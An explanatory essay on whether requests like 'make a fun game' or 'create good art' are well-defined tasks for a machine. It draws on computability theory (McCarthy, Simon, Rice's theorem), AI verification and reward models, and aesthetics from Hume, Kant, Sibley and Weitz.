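# Is "make a fun game" or "create good art" a well-defined task for a machine?

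## What it takes for a task to be well-defined

A task is well-defined when there is a settled way to tell whether a result succeeds. Sorting a list of names is well-defined because anyone can check whether the names are in order. Nobody has written down a comparable check for "make a fun game" or "create good art." People disagree about whether a machine given one of these requests has no real task or has a real task of a less familiar kind.

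Game designers ask whether "make a fun game" is a well-defined task because AI can now make games so quickly. Yuji Horii, the creator of Dragon Quest, made a game with AI in half an hour, and Dean (2026), in *This game was made with AI in 30 minutes*, immediately considered whether it was good. According to GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur*, the director of another game expects developers to get whole games from a prompt in five seconds and hopes those games will be bad. Artists have the same worry about pictures and music. Philosophers were arguing over whether taste follows rules long before computers existed. AI researchers also have a practical interest in the question, because their training methods work best when a program can check the answer, and there is no answer key for fun.

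### A test for proposed solutions

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, published the classic definition in 1956. *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* calls a problem well-defined "if there is a test which can be applied to ...". The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may run forever on a wrong one. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document McCarthy co-wrote that gave the field its name, is a little stricter. Its test settles mechanically "whether or not" an answer is valid, which suggests that it must also reject wrong answers.

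With such a test, a machine can find a solution whenever one exists, even without any knowledge of the subject. It goes through the candidates in order, but it can't wait for each result before moving on, because the test might never finish on some of them. So it runs the test for one step on the first candidate, then for two steps on each of the first two, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on, until a candidate passes. If there is no solution, the search runs forever. A video game is a finite file, so this procedure would eventually produce a fun game if someone could supply a test for fun.

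The catch is that the search could take impractically long. McCarthy likened the method to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay. In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, McCarthy (1982) admitted that the idea had not seemed promising even in 1952, when he first drafted the paper. The definition has held up better than the method, and two of the paper's side remarks apply to games and art. First, blind search does not allow for partial success, though it would help a great deal to know that an attempt is close. Second, some worthwhile problems are not well-defined. McCarthy's example is a problem whose answers are more or less satisfactory, with no way of deciding in reasonable time whether the current answer could be improved. A painter faces this problem when deciding whether a canvas is finished.

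### Problems that arrive without a test

Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, took up these untidy cases. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of six features:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might consider on the way.
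3. It can also represent the possible moves, including illegal ones that it might want to think about.
4. It can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's model predicts the effects of its actions with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Designing a house fails nearly all of these. At the outset there is no criterion for judging a design, and nobody can list in advance every structure and material an architect might consider (Simon's own list includes ice and camel hides). To explain how architects still design houses, Simon draws on Walter Reitman's study of a composer. *On fugues and functionalism* (2020) recounts that around 1960 Reitman and Marta Sánchez tape-recorded someone thinking aloud while writing a fugue at the piano, and that Reitman searched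 the 150-page transcript for ideas for a computer program. The composer began with almost no constraints beyond the requirement that the result be a fugue, and each decision added new ones. Simon's architect works the same way. Turning to the heating brings in a target temperature and a figure for the coldest night, so heating becomes a small, well-structured problem with a clear test, although the design as a whole remains ill structured.

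Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that AI would need no fundamentally new mechanism to handle the ill-structured ones. Even chess looked ill structured to him in practice. "Best move" has an exact meaning, but no machine can compute it by searching the whole game, so a program maximises an approximate score instead. This score is a proxy measure, a computable number used in place of the quality that people care about. In 1973 chess programs played only modestly well. Programs with better proxies now play better than any human, which is good evidence for Simon's optimism, at least about chess.

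Simon's argument is weaker evidence about fugues than about chess. A chess program's proxy can be good or bad because games are won or lost, but a fugue has no such result to test a proxy against. Simon explains how a designer gathers requirements but not what makes them the right ones. He concedes that some appropriate criteria may never occur to the designer, so a house can pass every test its architect thought of and still be a poor house.

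A second difficulty is the number of people involved. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that problems of social policy are "wicked", whereas science had developed by working on "tame" ones, partly because a plural society has no undisputed public good. They were writing about planning, but the point also applies to games. Simon's architect learns some of the requirements by talking to the client and draws others from memory and reference books as the design goes on. The client's answers leave the goals far from complete. When the clients are a million players who want different things, more conversation may only make their disagreement clearer.

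### Five questions

Arguments about whether a machine can have "make a fun game" as a task tend to run five questions together:

- Has anyone specified what success is?
- Can an algorithm decide, for every candidate, whether it succeeds?
- Can a machine find a successful result at reasonable cost?
- Can someone check a given result cheaply?
- Can a machine learn the standard from examples?

A request is underspecified if many very different results would satisfy it, or if nobody ever fixed its success conditions. Only the second can make a task ill-defined. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example "Name a Dutch soccer player." This task has thousands of right answers and is still well-defined. The variety of fun games therefore doesn't by itself make "make a fun game" ill-defined. If the task is ill-defined, it is because no one has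 fixed what counts as fun.

**Decidability.** An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that reaches its result in finitely many steps and takes no insight or ingenuity to follow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains. A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm answers every instance correctly, and undecidable if none does. The standard undecidable question is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input.

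The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a version of the proof. Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a program stops on a given input. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Mathematicians extend the result to other problems by reduction. They translate every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a method for solving the second would also solve the first. Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do.

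The halting problem is perfectly specified, since everyone knows what it means for a program to stop. A question needs an exact meaning like this before anyone can prove it undecidable. The proof rules out a single method that is right about all programs, but particular programs can still be easy to judge, and plenty obviously stop. According to the same encyclopedia entry, a machine could judge whether a digital source deserves trust only after someone had given "trust" a computational interpretation. "Fun" would likewise need a computational interpretation before a machine could judge whether a game is fun.

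Some decidable problems are intractable, meaning that they can be solved in principle, but the computation required grows too fast for anyone to solve large instances. For example, one can check whether a logical formula is true in every case by writing out all the combinations of true and false for its variables, but thirty variables already produce more than a billion combinations.

Computer scientists often show that a problem is probably intractable by showing that it is NP-hard. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a machine can check quickly, such as a filled-in sudoku grid. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A famous example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest tour that visits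 every city exactly once (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*). NP-hardness concerns a problem's hardest instances, which may be nothing like the ones that usually arise. It also applies to the task exactly as stated, so a decent tour is often easy to find even though finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

**Ease of checking.** A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei points out that checking can also be the slower part, since anyone can invent a diet in a second but learning whether it does any good takes years. Checking matters so much to AI researchers because of reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train on. It helps if everyone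 agrees what good solutions are, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the result closely reflects quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of merely passed or failed. The last condition matches McCarthy's wish to know when one is close to a solution. Fun is hard to agree on and slow to check, since a person has to play the game.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, argued similarly in a post reprinted by MarketNews that older software automates what people can specify and newer software automates what they can verify, so creative work lags behind mathematics and code. This is a persuasive description of how training works, but there is less support for treating it as a law. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed, but he also says that benchmarks which are hard to check rarely become popular. His evidence therefore comes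 almost entirely from checkable tasks and can't show how badly AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

**Learning from examples.** Nobody has written rules that identify a beagle from the pixels of a photograph. Melanie Mitchell describes the alternative in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. A neural network takes in the pixels, transforms them through layers of arithmetic, and outputs the breed. In training, it compares its answers with the correct ones for many labelled photographs and adjusts the arithmetic to reduce its errors. This kind of machine learning uses judgments about examples instead of the definitions that older programs needed. The same approach can produce a reward model, which predicts which of several results people will prefer and so provides a score when there is no other way to check them.

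A trained judge of this kind is an algorithm that scores any game in finite time, so "make a game that this judge scores above 90" meets McCarthy's definition. The remaining doubt is whether its scores match what people meant by "fun". A pedigree can settle a question about a dog's breed, but the only way to check a score for fun is to ask more people.

### Four jobs

The answers also depend on what the machine has to do. "Make a fun game" could stand for any of these:

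- *Judge every possible game.* Given any program whatever, say whether it is a fun game.
- *Produce one good game.* Hand over a single game that is fun.
- *Produce the best game.* Hand over a game that no other game beats for fun.
- *Please a given audience.* Make a game that, say, most of the forty children in this after-school club will choose to play again next week.

| | Judge every game | Produce one good game | Produce the best game | Please the club |
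|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is success specified? | Only if someone draws a line through all games, however strange | Well enough, if people agree on some clear cases | Only if someone can rank every game against every other | Yes |
| Can an algorithm decide it? | Not for many exact definitions of fun | It need not rule on every game | Only under tight limits, such as a maximum file size | The children decide, in a week |
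| Can a machine find a success at reasonable cost? | There is nothing to find; the cost is in the verdicts | Human designers do, so nothing rules it out | No known way | Probably, with some failures |
| Is a result cheap to check? | One verdict may be; the judge's whole record is not | An afternoon of play | No, because every rival counts | Forty children and a week |
| Can a machine learn the standard? | Roughly, for games like existing ones | Plausibly | Least of all, since examples run out at the top | Most directly, from the children's own choices |

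Judging every possible work is a decision problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as deciding which things belong to a given set, here the set of fun games. Undecidability proofs are about problems of this kind. A machine that only has to produce one good game can avoid every program it finds hard to judge. A machine that always produced *Tetris* would succeed, which suggests that people who ask for a fun game also want something new. Requiring novelty makes the task harder, but the machine still doesn't have to judge every possible work.

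There may be no best game, just as there is no largest whole number. Limiting the search to one-gigabyte files makes the list of candidates finite, so a full ranking of them must have a top, but there are 2 to the power of 8 billion files to compare. McCarthy's remark about answers that one might still improve applies exactly to this search for the best game. Someone who would be happy with one good game has much less of a problem.

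In *Towards Automated Game Design*, Nelson and Mateas distinguish an open goal such as "design an interesting game", which relies on the system's own notion of interest, from a request for a game that has stated properties or suits a model of the player. Their prototype worked from stated properties. A user typed a noun and a verb, and the program assembled games lasting a few seconds that made sense and stayed close to the words. Given "shoot" and "pheasant", it produced one game about shooting a duck and another in which the player is the duck, because a duck was the nearest picture it had. The program could test whether a game was on topic, but that test didn't measure whether anyone would enjoy it.

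Naming an audience makes enjoyment part of the task again, and this version is the easiest of the four to make well-defined. It replaces a quality of the work with a fact about some people, namely whether they enjoy it. This barely changes the meaning of "fun", since a game that nobody enjoys is hardly a fun game. It fits "good art" less well, because many people think a painting can be good even if its first audience hated it, or bad even if everyone loves it. They will not accept "please these viewers" as a translation of "create good art", however carefully someone measures the pleasure.

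## The argument that taste follows no rules

Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have argued that no rule can settle whether a work is beautiful. This tradition supports people who refuse to accept "please these viewers" as a translation of "create good art". If the philosophers are right, nobody can write a checklist for good art. Their claim that taste follows no rules is well supported. The further conclusion that a machine asked for good art has no task is much weaker, because a rule is only one way of telling whether something has succeeded.

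### Why a list of features is never enough

The philosopher Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) gave the most careful version of the premise. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a painting uses pale colours. Seeing that it is serene, or that it lacks balance, also takes taste, by which Sibley meant an ability to notice things rather than personal likings. He called words like "serene", "graceful" and "trite" aesthetic terms.

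Sibley accepted that a vase is graceful because of ordinary features such as its curves, but denied that any list of such features could guarantee that it is graceful. For many other words, ordinary features can settle whether the word applies. Four equal sides and four right angles guarantee a square. "Intelligent" is looser, since no single ability is essential, but once someone has shown enough abilities, such as mastering facts, solving chess problems and following complicated instructions, nobody can deny that the word applies. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud voids it. But however fully someone describes a vase, a listener who has not seen it can still wonder whether it is graceful.

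Sibley had several reasons for this. Pale colours, slim shapes and gentle curves are typically found in delicate paintings, but just as often in insipid ones, so a painting with all these features may be merely washed out. The same feature can also help one work and ruin another, as when a regular metre gives one poem its power and makes another monotonous. Sibley thought more precise language would not help, even if people had a name or a sample for every shade and curve, because the quality depends on the exact combination, and a slight change might be enough to create or destroy it.

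Rules can still exclude some aesthetic descriptions. We can tell without seeing it that a painting of one or two bars of pale blue and pale grey on a fawn ground isn't garish. Within a narrow range, some aesthetic terms even come close to following a positive rule. For example, thinner glass is more delicate, other things being equal. Sibley regarded such cases as exceptional.

"Fun" is not quite one of Sibley's terms, because he set aside questions of liking, and calling a game fun at least partly means that people like it. His reasons still apply. Punishing difficulty makes one game gripping and another miserable. Two platform games can have the same jumps and enemies, yet one can feel much worse to play because it responds a fraction of a second later. There are also negative rules. A game that crashes on its title screen is not fun, and a program can check for that. A developer can automate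 many such checks, but a game that passes them all may still be dull.

### Open concepts

Three years before Sibley's paper, Morris Weitz made a related argument about the word "art" in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* (1956). He found that each of the famous definitions, such as "significant form" and the expression of emotion, leaves out something that the others treat as central. He concluded that the search for a definition was hopeless. He modeled his argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of the word "game". Wittgenstein told his readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games and see whether they have anything in common. Some games are not amusing, and some have no winner. He found only overlapping similarities, like the resemblances within a family. People explain the word by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are games.

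Weitz called a concept open if people can always revise the conditions for applying it. When a book like *Finnegans Wake* appears, no fact about it settles whether it is a novel. Critics have to decide whether it is similar enough to earlier novels to extend the word to it. Artists keep making things nobody foresaw, so Weitz thought a fixed definition of art would shut out the creativity people value in it.

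In 1965 Maurice Mandelbaum, in *Family Resemblances and Generalization Concerning the Arts*, replied that a common feature need not be visible. Family members resemble one another because they share ancestors, but nobody can see ancestry by looking at a face. Games might likewise share a purpose. This is a good objection to Wittgenstein's method, but it is little help to a machine, because even if all games exist to absorb people, a designer still has to find out which games will absorb them.

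The openness of art as a concept mostly causes trouble for a machine that has to judge every possible work, since a machine that only has to produce a painting can stick to a portrait in oils. Weitz's remarks about praise raise a bigger problem. "This is a work of art" can describe a thing or praise it, and Weitz thought the famous definitions of art were really recommendations about what to praise. Clive Bell and Roger Fry defined art as significant form when storytelling dominated painting, and the valuable part of their theory was the advice to look at line and colour again. Weitz thought debates about excellence were the best thing in aesthetics, and he did not expect them to end. A request for "good art" does not tell a machine which side to take in those debates.

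Game designers' definitions of fun fit this pattern. Raph Koster (2004), in *A Theory of Fun for Game Design*, traces the fun of games to learning, arguing that players enjoy mastering a pattern and get bored when there is nothing left to master. This explains why adults tire of noughts and crosses, but not why friends enjoy a party game they mastered years ago. Like Bell and Fry, Koster gives good advice in the form of a definition. Robin Hunicke, Marc LeBlanc and Robert Zubek (2004), in *MDA*, proposed replacing the vague word "fun" with more specific terms, and listed eight kinds of enjoyment, including challenge, fellowship and discovery. A request for a game of discovery gives a machine more guidance than a request for a fun one, but a game full of things to discover can still be bad.

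The philosopher Berys Gaut tried to say more about art than Weitz had without going back to a strict definition. As Helliwell explains in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art* (2024), Gaut's cluster account lists ten properties that count towards something's being art. A thing with all ten is art, a thing with some of them may be, and a thing with none is not. No single property on the list is essential. Helliwell goes through the list for works made with AI:

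| Property | Can AI works have it? |
|---|---|
| Positive aesthetic qualities, such as beauty | Yes |
| Expressing emotion | Depends on whether it is enough that viewers find the work expressive |
| Intellectual challenge | Yes |
| Formal complexity and coherence | Yes |
| Capacity to convey complex meanings | Yes, but probably only if people are involved |
| An individual point of view | No |
| Creative imagination | Depends on what counts as imagination |
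| A high degree of skill | Yes |
| Belonging to an established art form | Yes |
| Coming from an intention to make art | Yes, but probably only if people are involved |

Helliwell concludes that AI works can be art. Gaut's list of properties sets no minimum number that a work must have, and one of Yves Klein's plain blue canvases arguably lacks five of them without anyone denying that it is art. Helliwell also suggests that developers could use the list to choose what to improve, such as formal coherence. That makes the list more useful to a machine than Weitz's account. It is still not a test for good art, because it sets no threshold and some of the properties, such as beauty, are themselves matters of taste.

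### Pleasure that claims everyone's agreement

People argue about taste a lot, which is odd if taste follows no rules. Immanuel Kant tried to explain this in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, Kant thought that a judgment of beauty rests on the judge's own pleasure, so nobody can prove it or use a rule to compel anyone else to accept it. Yet he thought the judge also claims that everyone else ought to share the pleasure. Kant called things that people merely like, such as a favorite dish, "agreeable" rather than "beautiful", because people don't demand that others agree about them.

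Kant thought that this demand was legitimate because the pleasure comes from capacities that everyone uses to perceive ordinary objects. Normally the understanding supplies a concept, such as "green" or "square", and the imagination organises what the senses deliver to fit that concept. When someone looks at a beautiful object, the two work in harmony without settling on any concept, and the person feels this "free play" as pleasure. Critics object that if free play occurs in all perception, everything should look beautiful. If it requires something extra, people might all be able to agree that a thing is green and square without being obliged to agree that it is beautiful. Commentators still disagree about whether Kant can answer this objection. It threatens his justification of the demand, but he was surely right that someone who calls a film a masterpiece is demanding agreement as well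 as reporting enjoyment.

Kant grouped games that merely pass the time with table decorations and background music at banquets, and he separated all of these from fine art. On this view, fun belongs with the agreeable. If one child enjoys a game and another doesn't, neither owes the other agreement, so counting the children who enjoyed it can settle whether it was fun for them. Counting viewers can't settle whether a painting is beautiful, because calling it beautiful is a claim about how people ought to respond. This explains why naming an audience works well for "make a fun game" but badly for "create good art". The line between games and art is less neat in practice, because players also argue about whether a game is a masterpiece, which is a claim about how others ought to respond to it.

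### Critics as a standard

A generation before Kant, David Hume looked for a way to settle these arguments. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he agreed that nobody can work out the rules of composition by pure reasoning, but he did not think that all tastes are equal. He wrote that ranking the poet John Ogilby with Milton would be as extravagant as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. His standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, sensitivity to fine details, practice, experience in comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice.

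Hume illustrated sensitivity with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other notices a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume added that the men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Art usually offers no such physical proof, and the nearest equivalent in Hume's essay is lasting admiration. Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later, but a test that takes so long is hardly practical for scoring a machine's work.

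Hume's proposal is a way to judge success without a rule. If people choose a panel of critics and agree to accept its verdict, a picture either satisfies the panel or doesn't. This is slower and more expensive than McCarthy's mechanical test. The harder problem is choosing the panel. Hume said that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. This is partly true, but people often judge a critic's taste by whether it matches their own. Researchers can measure how far qualified judges agree by collecting ratings.

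Hume admitted that no standard can settle some disagreements about taste. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person likes comedy best while another likes tragedy. Hume considered these differences blameless. He also thought that a critic must judge a speech from the position of its intended audience, and every work by its purpose, which is to persuade in oratory and to instruct in history. Even ideal critics therefore need to know who a work is for and what it is meant to do. Experienced players might agree about which of two puzzle games has the better puzzles, but their experience can't settle whether puzzle games are more fun than racing games.

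### Ten thousand choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has a different reason for thinking that a request for art leaves too much open, one that concerns how people make art more than how they judge it. In the 2024 New Yorker essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang proposed that art results from making many choices. By a deliberately oversimplified count of one choice per word, a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, Chiang wrote in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In an interview with The Public's Radio, *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas*, Chiang repeated that nobody can specify much in a short prompt.

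A prompt leaves most of a story open. If writing a story takes ten thousand choices, each between two options, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible stories. A prompt that settles a hundred of those choices divides that number by 2 to the power of 100, but 2 to the power of 9,900 stories still fit.

Chiang is therefore right that short prompts are underspecified, but a task can be well-defined and still have many right answers, like naming a Dutch soccer player. Human artists also work from short requests. An editor who asks a novelist for "a ghost story of about ten thousand words for the Christmas issue" has made fewer choices than Chiang's hundred-word prompter, yet nobody concludes that the novelist has no task. The novelist makes the remaining choices, and the story is the novelist's art. Chiang's argument gives good reason to doubt that someone who types a short prompt is an artist,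 but much less reason to doubt that the request can succeed.

The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, objected that users can make many more choices by repeatedly re-prompting. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, also rejected Chiang's conclusion, arguing that AI art is real but not revolutionary. Ordinary art also involves plenty of revision. In *Can Computers Create Art?*, the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann (2018) described a painter who starts with a vague idea, sketches it, steps back, and changes the plan as the painting develops.

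The objection is correct, but re-prompting adds choices slowly. Picking the best of a thousand drafts amounts to only about ten two-way choices, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. To supply thousands of choices, a user would have to go through the story line by line and ask for particular changes. By then the user would be doing much of a writer's work, and Chiang's generalisation would be no reason to deny that the result was art.

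### From "no rule" to "no task"

The lack of a rule would make the task ill-defined only if people needed a rule to tell whether a result succeeds. Sibley's own account of how people learn aesthetic words counts against that. Adults teach children the word "lovely" by drawing their attention to roses and autumn leaves, and critics teach subtler words in much the same way, by pointing, comparing, and repeating themselves. Learners then apply the words to new cases without following a rule. A trained classifier, such as the network that recognises beagles, also learns from examples.

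Sibley would have resisted this comparison. He imagined a man with no taste who hides the fact by working out generalisations from things other people call delicate. The man often says the right thing, but he "has not seen, but guessed", and a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations. This describes a classifier quite well. But whether a machine sees delicacy is a separate issue from whether its verdicts are reliable. A machine can have a task without any experience of delicacy, as long as there is a reliable way to tell when it has succeeded.

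The more serious worry is whether a trained judge is reliable, which only experiments can show. The worry is greatest when a program searches for the highest-scoring work, because the search will favour any bad work that the judge overrates.

Sibley's view is probably compatible with an accurate classifier. The classifier would work out whether a picture is "delicate" from its pixel values, which are ordinary features, and Sibley already held that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. He could probably have accepted a fixed relation between the pixels and the verdict. He argued that nobody is obliged to agree that a picture is delicate on the basis of a description in ordinary terms. Nobody would be obliged to agree after reading a printout of the millions of numbers inside a network either, and a viewer who doubted the network's output would look at the picture. A machine might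 therefore predict people's judgments of taste even though people cannot reach those judgments by applying a rule. The stronger claim that no program can compute beauty would need a mathematical argument.

People also commission art without defining it. Hertzmann gives the example of an art director who needs a new magazine cover every month. The director starts with a rough idea, hires an illustrator to explore it, and chooses among the results. Nobody writes down what makes a cover good, but everyone can tell whether the illustrator has delivered, because the director either accepts a design or asks for another. Weitz similarly thought that people could close an open concept for a special purpose, as critics do when they discuss surviving Greek tragedies instead of tragedy in general. The magazine closes the concept of a good picture by fixing a subject, a readership, and a person who decides.

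The director's standard may change as the sketches come in, much as the composer in Reitman's study picked up new constraints while writing the fugue. The task is then less settled at the start than at the end, but illustrators still finish covers under these conditions.

### Whose verdict counts, and whose work it is

Without the art director, "make a good picture" is no longer well-defined, because nobody has said who decides. "Make a fun game" has the same problem. The request might come from a parent with a bored six-year-old or from a competitive strategy player, and the child and the strategy player probably won't enjoy the same game. If Hume was right about blameless differences, no expertise could show that one of them has the correct idea of fun. The user can fix this by saying who will play, and the machine can ask if the user forgets. "Good art" is harder to fix, because someone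 who names a panel of judges can still believe afterwards that the panel got it wrong.

Some philosophers also think that whether something is art depends on who made it and why, so examining the work alone cannot settle the question. Gaut's account has one necessary condition, that a work of art must be the product of an action. Helliwell thinks that AI works can meet it, at least when a person selects the output. Gaut had already allowed that a piece of driftwood can become art when someone chooses it for a gallery.

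Hertzmann sets a stricter standard, holding that art is something social agents make. Hermerén, in *Art and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as doubting that any software system "in our current understanding could be called an artist". Hermerén also discusses whether an artist needs freedom. A program can learn, adapt and surprise its programmer, but human freedom involves motives, plans, and the ability to have chosen differently. Hermerén says one can argue that making art requires this human kind of freedom, but acknowledges that people with other theories of art may disagree.

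People already think this way about some things besides art. An apology from a program is not worth much, however well it reads, because the recipient wanted one from the person who wronged them. The songwriter Nick Cave reacted similarly when a fan sent him lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style. According to Hermerén, Cave called them "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". He also disliked the lyrics themselves, but better ones would not have answered his complaint about mockery.

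If Hertzmann is right, "create good art" includes a definite condition about the maker, which current software fails to meet. A person using the software could meet it, and Hertzmann regards the human as the author of the images such programs produce. Someone who just wants a good picture for the hallway may not care about the condition. It matters even less for fun, because people can enjoy a game without knowing who or what made it.

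## Arguments from undecidability

Philosophers of taste left open whether a program could compute beauty. Some logicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that no program could, or have made similar claims about music and stories. Their arguments start from the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. The proofs work for some exact definitions of fun, but they are about judging every possible work rather than making a good one.

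### Hiding a program inside a game

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting problem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. His theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it contains the word "dragon", which a text search can settle.

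Being a fun game looks like a property of behaviour. Suppose someone has a perfect fun-detector, a program that reads the code of any game and always correctly reports whether the game is fun. Now take any program P and build this game around it:

1. The game shows a blank screen while it runs P unseen.
2. If P stops, the game starts *Tetris*.

If P stops, the player gets *Tetris*, which is fun. If P never stops, the player gets a blank screen forever, which isn't. The detector's output for this game would therefore show whether P stops. Since P could be any program, the detector would solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

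P might be a program that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about whole numbers and stops only if it finds one. Anyone who could tell whether the resulting game was fun could then settle the conjecture. A professional reviewer couldn't tell either, because after a week of blank screen they still wouldn't know whether *Tetris* would ever start.

The game has to be able to run any P, so the proof needs a Turing-complete game language, meaning one that can express any computation a computer can carry out, given enough time and memory. General-purpose programming languages qualify. A puzzle editor that only lets designers arrange crates on a small grid does not, because a program can check every position the crates could reach. Strictly speaking, no real console qualifies either. Its memory is finite, so a hidden program that takes no input must eventually stop or return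 to an earlier state and repeat forever. Tracking all the states would reveal which, but in practice there are far too many to track.

The proof also assumes that play can go on forever, which is harder to accept. If P stops after a thousand years, the game counts as fun under the proof, even though players would see only a blank screen for their entire lives. "Fun" could instead mean that a particular group of players would enjoy the first hour. At sixty frames a second, an hour has 216,000 frames. A controller with ten buttons allows 1,024 combinations in each frame, so there are 1,024 to the power of 216,000 ways to play. That number is enormous but finite, so a detector could in principle run every session for an hour, without needing to know what P does later. It would still have to predict whether the players would enjoy what they saw, but Rice's theorem doesn't make that question about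 people undecidable.

A further assumption is that fun depends only on behaviour, so that two games which respond identically to every input are equally fun. This is reasonable for fun, but less so for art if, as some philosophers think, being art depends on who made the work and why. Rice's theorem would not apply to art in that sense, although a program still couldn't determine a picture's origins from its pixels alone.

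Even with all these assumptions, the theorem only rules out a detector that always answers and is always right. A games shop could still use an imperfect rule, such as rejecting anything that shows a blank screen for more than a minute. The rule would wrongly exclude a game that shows a blank screen for an hour and then turns into *Tetris*, but that mistake wouldn't matter to customers.

### Music that no program can check

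Young (2023) makes five claims of this kind about music in *Undecidability Results and Their Relevance in Modern Music Making*. The best concerns Ableton Live, a program for recording, arranging and processing sound. Young argues that it is Turing-complete by describing how to build a Turing machine in it. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In Young's version, the tape is an unlimited audio recording, and each symbol is a sound in its own frequency range. A sampler reads the recording, a filter and a level-follower identify the symbol, and chains of effects select the next step.

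Young's construction writes a symbol by changing the volume of the track. This doesn't seem to work, because changing the volume doesn't move a sound into another frequency range, and the original recording is still there when the machine comes back to it. The conclusion is probably still right, because the sampler in the construction runs on Max for Live, an add-on that lets musicians write their own programs.

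If Ableton is Turing-complete, Young's application of Rice's theorem is sound. For example, an artist might want a sound installation that runs indefinitely and is never dissonant, where "dissonant" has an exact definition, such as having a lot of energy at two frequencies that beat against each other. No program can check this for every possible installation, because an installation could run a program P silently and play a dissonant chord if P stops. Young makes the same claim about game soundtracks that have to respond to the player "in a logical way", but the theorem can't apply until someone defines "logical" exactly. The artist also only has to check one installation, which may not require solving the halting problem. An installation that only chooses from five harmonious notes, for instance, will never be dissonant.

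Young's argument about audio effects has a gap. A sound engineer wants to know whether an effect will produce the desired output from every input, and Young treats the effect as an equation over the real numbers. An algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers is true if the statement uses only addition, multiplication and order. Young notes that no algorithm can do this once the statements can include the sine function. (A sine wave crosses zero at evenly spaced points forever, so a formula can use it to pick out the whole numbers, whose arithmetic is undecidable.) Young then concludes "by analogy" that no algorithm can answer the engineer's question.

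A reduction has to translate a known undecidable problem into the new one, but Young does the reverse, translating audio into equations. That shows only that audio questions are among the questions about real numbers, many of which are easy, such as what 1 + 1 equals. Digital audio also doesn't use real numbers. One second of mono sound at a standard rate has 44,100 samples, so at 24 bits per sample there are 2^1,058,400 possible one-second clips. The engineer could in principle try every clip of a fixed length.

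#### Rhythm and tuning

Young's argument about rhythm and tuning relies on Hilbert's tenth problem. David Hilbert asked for a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed the proof that no such method exists. Young presents this as the undecidability of multiplying unknown integers, but the proof also needs addition. The theory of whole numbers with only multiplication or only addition is decidable.

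Young's rhythm example asks whether beats from two different rhythms can coincide at a given time. Suppose one drum sounds every 3 beats, starting at beat 0, and another sounds every 4 beats, starting at beat 1. They coincide when 3m = 1 + 4n for some whole numbers m and n, such as m = 3 and n = 2, which gives beat 9. If they sound every 4 and every 6 beats instead, with the same starting points, they never coincide, because one lands on even beats and the other on odd ones. In general, two regular rhythms coincide exactly when the largest number that divides both periods also divides the gap between their starting points, which is easy to check. If the periods are unknown but the meeting time is fixed, the composer only has to try periods up to that time. So Young's claim is false as it stands.

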